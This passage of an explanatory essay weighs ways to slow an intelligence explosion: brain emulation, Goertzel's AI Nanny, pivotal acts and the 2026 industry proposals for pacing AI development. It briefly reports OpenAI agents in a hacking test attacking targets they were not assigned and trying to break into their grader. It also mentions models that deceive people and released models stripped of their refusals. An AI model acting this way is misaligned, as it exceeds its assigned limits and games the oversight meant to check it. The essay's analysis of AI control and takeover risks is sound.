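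Trying for emulation may produce neuromorphic AI instead, and whether the attempt is worth the risk depends on how likely that is. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that building AI directly carries a 30% risk of disaster and neuromorphic AI carries a 40% risk. Emulation carries a 10% risk in the first transition and 15% in the second, leaving a 76.5% chance of a good outcome (0.90 × 0.85). Trying for emulation is then safer than building AI directly only if the chance of getting neuromorphic AI instead is below about 39%. Attempting emulation can therefore be riskier than building AI directly, even when achieving it would be safer.

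Part of this objection has become outdated since 2014. The leading AI systems are now built on neural networks, which early researchers loosely modelled on nerve cells, but developers didn't need detailed brain maps to build them. Brain research could still give AI developers useful ideas, but stopping it would no longer keep them from building powerful systems that nobody fully understands.

### How close is brain emulation?

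By October 2026 nobody had uploaded a human or any other mammal. In 1986, biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of a small worm with 302 neurons. The FlyWire consortium published one for the brain of an adult fruit fly in October 2024, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In April 2025, an American project called MICrONS published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, roughly a five-hundredth of the whole brain, containing about 200,000 cells and 500 million connections.

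A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's. Between 1986 and 2024, the number of neurons in the largest complete map doubled about every four years and four months. At that pace, a map of a human brain would be finished soon after 2100. To meet Yudkowsky's date of 2040, the number would have to double every ten months from 2024. Progress has come in jumps, so neither figure is a forecast. Most of the labour is correcting the errors a computer makes when it traces each cell, which took about 33 person-years for the fly. The same methods would take about 20 million person-years for a human brain.

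A wiring map also leaves out information needed to simulate a mind. Philip Shiu and colleagues reported in 2024 that they had connected very simple simulated neurons according to the fly's wiring. The model correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming, even though it leaves out most of the chemistry. But it doesn't reproduce a particular fly's memories or its full behaviour. Researchers have had the worm's wiring for forty years and still can't simulate everything the worm does, partly because the diagram doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with experience.

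Better AI is the most likely way to speed up uploading, since it could do the tracing and help fit the models to recordings of living brains. That puts uploading in the same position as nanotechnology. Yudkowsky got the dates wrong, but he was right when he told den Otter that AI would be far ahead of uploading.

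## Could a limited AI do the job instead?

AI is now ahead of both nanotechnology and uploading, so the most plausible earlier technology left is a limited AI, strong enough to hold back an intelligence explosion but too limited to start one. Timing is less of a problem than with the other two, since a limited AI should come before superintelligence, though in a hard takeoff it might come only days before. But people would have to control a machine powerful enough to restrain everyone else's AI systems.

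### The obedient machine

In January 1999, members of the Extropians list were discussing a nanotechnology arms race and a "genie machine" that would design whatever its owner wanted. Brown thought nobody was likely to get one. In a passage Clemmensen quoted on 21 January, Brown argued that the builders would have to make a fully sentient AI and then "lobotomize" it, presumably by altering its goals. Even if they managed that, he expected someone to decide to free one within a week. Clemmensen agreed, and asked why the list was discussing attack and defence if nanotechnology implied superintelligence.

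Brown pictured builders making a free mind first and an obedient one afterwards. Developers have instead trained language models to follow instructions, well before the models could do much of an engineer's work, so an obedient design machine looks less far-fetched than it did in 1999. Brown's worry that someone would free such a machine has held up better, since users have often removed a model's trained refusals soon after a company released it for anyone to download.

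The first owner could prevent this by having the only such machine or by policing everyone else's. Either way, the machine would probably have to do much of the work.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a machine to police dangerous technology worldwide. It would limit the singularity to what Max More had called a Surge while people worked out what kind of singularity they wanted and how to get it. Goertzel called the machine a nanny because a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then leaves.

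Goertzel wanted to connect the Nanny to worldwide surveillance, online and in the physical world. It would also control a huge number of robots, robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems in people's homes. Its builders would program it to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and to prevent any technology that threatened its ability to do its job. They would also give it several restraints:

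- a strong inhibition against changing its own goals
- a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence
- a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance
- openness to suggestions from thoughtful people that it has misunderstood its goals
- an obligation to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years

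He argued that nobody can halt technology, and that each advance lets smaller and less skilled groups do more damage while making them harder to monitor. He thought a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could reliably bring about a good singularity. He also thought a permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable, although in a later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), he considered a Nanny that would prevent the singularity forever.

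Goertzel called the Nanny mildly superhuman, but he also suggested that it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes. A mind like that would probably count as a superintelligence. Its builders would then be relying on its goals, rather than any lack of ability, to limit what it does.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised roughly this objection. According to *Nanny AI*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of AI safety ideas, they argued that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a friendly superintelligence. Goertzel's own list of restraints supports their argument. The Nanny has to predict what billions of people would think of plans they have never heard of, so that it can avoid doing what a strong majority would oppose. It also has to allow research on the kind of machine it is meant to prevent if it is to hand over power to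 a more intelligent AI. A strong inhibition against changing its goals could also keep its builders from correcting a mistake.

Goertzel admitted that specifying the Nanny's goals was a tough problem without a perfect solution. He relied on instructing the Nanny to be open to criticism, but accepted that it might misinterpret that instruction too. He answered only "Oops" when considering what would happen if someone noticed a fatal flaw just after the launch, when nobody could undo it.

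Nobody knew how to keep a machine's goals fixed while it repeatedly redesigned itself, but Goertzel had a good reply, which was that the Nanny wouldn't redesign itself much. That removes one of the hardest problems but leaves the others. He was less convincing in answering Steve Omohundro, the founder of Self-Aware Systems, who argued that almost any AI would seek resources and power. Goertzel thought this applied mainly to machines competing with rivals of similar strength, which the Nanny wouldn't have. But the Nanny would have enormous power from the start, and an instruction to prevent anything that threatened it.

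Goertzel expected advanced AI to have goals its builders wrote down explicitly, as in his own project, OpenCog. He conceded that a Nanny might be harder to make from a system its designers understood poorly. The leading systems of 2026 are trained neural networks, which are much closer to that kind of system. Developers can train such a network to follow a rule but can't simply write the rule into it.

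The planned handover addresses one of Caplan's worries about world government. Nobody could force a human government to give up control of the world after twenty years, but engineers could in principle build a machine that does so on schedule, if its goals lasted that long. Goertzel admitted that 200 years was arbitrary. If people learned how to make a friendly superintelligence after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180. If they still didn't know after 200, he suggested launching the Nanny again.

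Somebody would also have to put the Nanny in charge. Goertzel thought one party might do this without asking anybody else, or the most powerful governments might do it together by cooperating far more closely than they do now. Acting alone requires a dominant technology and a lead over others. One reader objected that several human-level AIs would probably appear at about the same time, and that the Nanny might not be the most powerful of them.

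The second way makes the Nanny look unnecessary. Governments that could agree to put a machine in charge of them all could presumably agree to slow down AI research, and they would give up much less of their independence by doing so. A Nanny would have an advantage only if governments could reach an agreement once but couldn't keep it for decades.

### One decisive act

Some people would use an early AI only once. Andrew Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) defines a pivotal act as a single, large act that changes the world enough to turn humanity away from a dangerous path. In discussions of AI safety, the term usually means using an early AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. In Yudkowsky's best-known example, the AI makes nanotechnology that disables the specialised chips other projects would need. He offered this to show roughly how much power a pivotal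 act requires, not as a plan.

A pivotal act would also use nanotechnology to slow an intelligence explosion, but AI would come first and build it. This plan accepts Fabulich's argument that anyone who wanted nanotechnology before AI would need AI to finish developing it. The first project would still need a lead, because it has to complete the act before a second project has an equally capable AI.

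It also needs an AI of the right strength. Let p be the least capable AI that could carry out the act, and c the most capable one that its builders could reliably control. The plan can work only if

p ≤ c.

Yudkowsky doubts that a limited AI could do the job today. He thinks an AI weak enough to be safe would be too weak to stop others from building a dangerous one, and that an AI strong enough to stop them could kill everyone if its builders had made a mistake about its goals.

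A single scale of capability is too simple, though, because a program might be brilliant at chemistry and have no information about people. In online discussions of Yudkowsky's argument, some participants hoped that a program that only calculates how groups of atoms behave could help human engineers design an assembler. Others replied that engineers already had some designs for tiny machines, and that the hard part was putting the atoms together. Yudkowsky expects nanotechnology to require general AI. Even if he is wrong and the engineers succeed, their assembler would also make much faster computers possible, so they would have to act before anyone used those computers to build a superintelligence.

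Critch objected to pivotal acts mainly because, as he had argued in an earlier post, planning one has bad consequences even if nobody carries it out. A company that intends to override every other developer gives the others, and their governments, good reason to fear it, race it or shut it down. It also has a strong motive for secrecy, which makes it harder for outsiders to catch its mistakes. The owner of the first assembler would have had the same problem with nuclear-armed rivals.

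Critch suggested looking for ways to make the world equally safe through many acts by many people and institutions. This would take more coordination, but he thought it might be more feasible and involve less extreme risks. One of his examples was an "AI immune system", a phrase that recalls Drexler's active shields.

Yudkowsky doubted that the example would work as Critch wanted. A commenter on Critch's post explained the disagreement using the Overton window, the range of policies that people with political influence will seriously consider. According to the commenter, Yudkowsky thought that any act that would be enough lay outside the window, while Critch thought that plans outside it weren't worth their downsides and that a series of acceptable steps could be enough. Yudkowsky answered that an AI immune system would also require steps that people currently found unacceptable. Another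 reader thought the gradual approach had so little hope of working that it was no reason to rule out a pivotal act.

Both men could be right about 2022, when few industry leaders were asking to slow down. But the range of acceptable policies can change quickly, and it had changed by the summer of 2026.

### Slowing down by agreement

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signers included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signers wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

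The signatories wanted the ability to slow down if necessary but did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026) points out. OpenAI responded that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* (2026). John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that the companies should start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

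This approach relies on agreement, whereas the early proposal relied on the owner of the first assemblers having enough power to stop everybody else. Rivals of similar strength could agree to slow down together, and they would need technology mainly to check that the others were keeping their promises.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the problem in its title. A company that carries on can take customers from a rival that slows down, and it avoids losing its own customers to a rival that carries on. Each company is therefore better off carrying on, regardless of what the other does, even if both would prefer to slow down together.

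Monitoring can change this. If inspectors would discover a broken promise within a month, a cheat could gain only about a month before everyone else found out and sped up again. Any company that can accept falling a month behind can therefore make the promise. Good surveillance between equals can then show each side that it doesn't have to hurry, even though such surveillance could make an arms race more dangerous.

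Training a large model takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so outside monitors have some chance of noticing it. They would find it much harder to see what a company's researchers do with a finished model. Limited AI could help by searching computing records that are too long for people to read, although each side would then have to trust the software.

The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* (2026) is pessimistic about such checks, because nobody can inspect a model the way they inspect a reactor. It also argues that restrictions move AI development elsewhere without stopping it. Within a year of American controls on advanced chips, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing chips for Huawei that the controls were meant to block. This is good evidence against relying on export controls, but China had never agreed to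 them, so it is weaker evidence against a slowdown that both countries want.

Governments do have some power over companies at home. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own. But a company can stop offering a model to customers and still use it to develop the next one, which is what worried the signatories.

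### What Amodei asked for

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been helping to build its successors, and its progress had sped up drastically since about that summer. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Brown had expected a person to set an obedient machine free, but nobody had to free these agents before they attacked targets they hadn't been assigned and tried to break into the program that was grading them.

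Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
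2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult and need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

The first step partly answers the comparison with reactors, because the evaluators would inspect the company as well as the model. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026) quotes him as saying that they could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else.

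Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, without halting training. He thought the 2023 proposals for a pause had made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. The models of 2026 could deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers had something to study. If he is right, a year of delay is far more useful now than it would have been in 1999. Had nanotechnology been used to hold AI back then, most of the delay would have passed before useful experiments were possible.

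*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support for the plan, and that Altman promised to admit evaluators too. It also reports that President Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep American dominance.

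The industry's support was also vaguer than it sounded. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* (2026) notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and that Musk's entire reply was "Dario is right."

### Two weeks between generations

Part of the first step has happened. In October, Anthropic agreed to an independent assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In November, METR reported that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. By then, the White House had published a voluntary accord recommending similar steps across the industry, and the United States and China had agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

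But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), writes that the evaluators haven't received the full access that Amodei promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. This is a serious gap because rivals can trust a slowdown only if someone can check that it is happening.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) proposed legislation requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. Under the speed limit, a company that trained a new leading model would have to wait before using it to improve future ones. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted only 14 for now.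 Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thought a 14-day wait was almost nothing. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of models would follow once self-improvement took off, which he considers optimistic. Six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks, while six waits of the length Amodei recommends for everyone would add up to roughly the year or more that Amodei hoped to gain.

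A waiting period also changes Yudkowsky's arithmetic from the 1990s, which fitted an unlimited number of doublings into four years. If every doubling requires a new model and every new model has to wait w days, n doublings take at least n × w days, and the infinity disappears. How much that helps depends on w:

| Waiting period | Delay over six generations | Most doublings possible in a year | Greatest increase in a year |
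|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12 weeks | 26 | about 67 million times |
| 60 days | about 1 year | 6 | 64 times |
| 90 days | about 18 months | 4 | 16 times |

Nobody expects models to double in ability every two weeks, but the table shows that a 14-day wait would do little to slow a very hard takeoff, while a 90-day wait could slow it substantially. The delays in the table are upper limits, because researchers could keep using older models during each wait.

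Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, wanted much more. The organisation's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given level of capability is developed in a country or internationally. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years. He thinks the American lead over China is nowhere near that long, so the two countries probably have to slow down together. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate.

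If China insisted on racing, Lifland would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down. He would then be relying on a lead over China again. Amodei's second step also relies on one, because companies in democratic countries can slow down without China only while they stay ahead of it. Amodei supports restricting sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them, partly to keep that lead. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is longer than Amodei does, and Lifland thinks it is too short for the work that remains.
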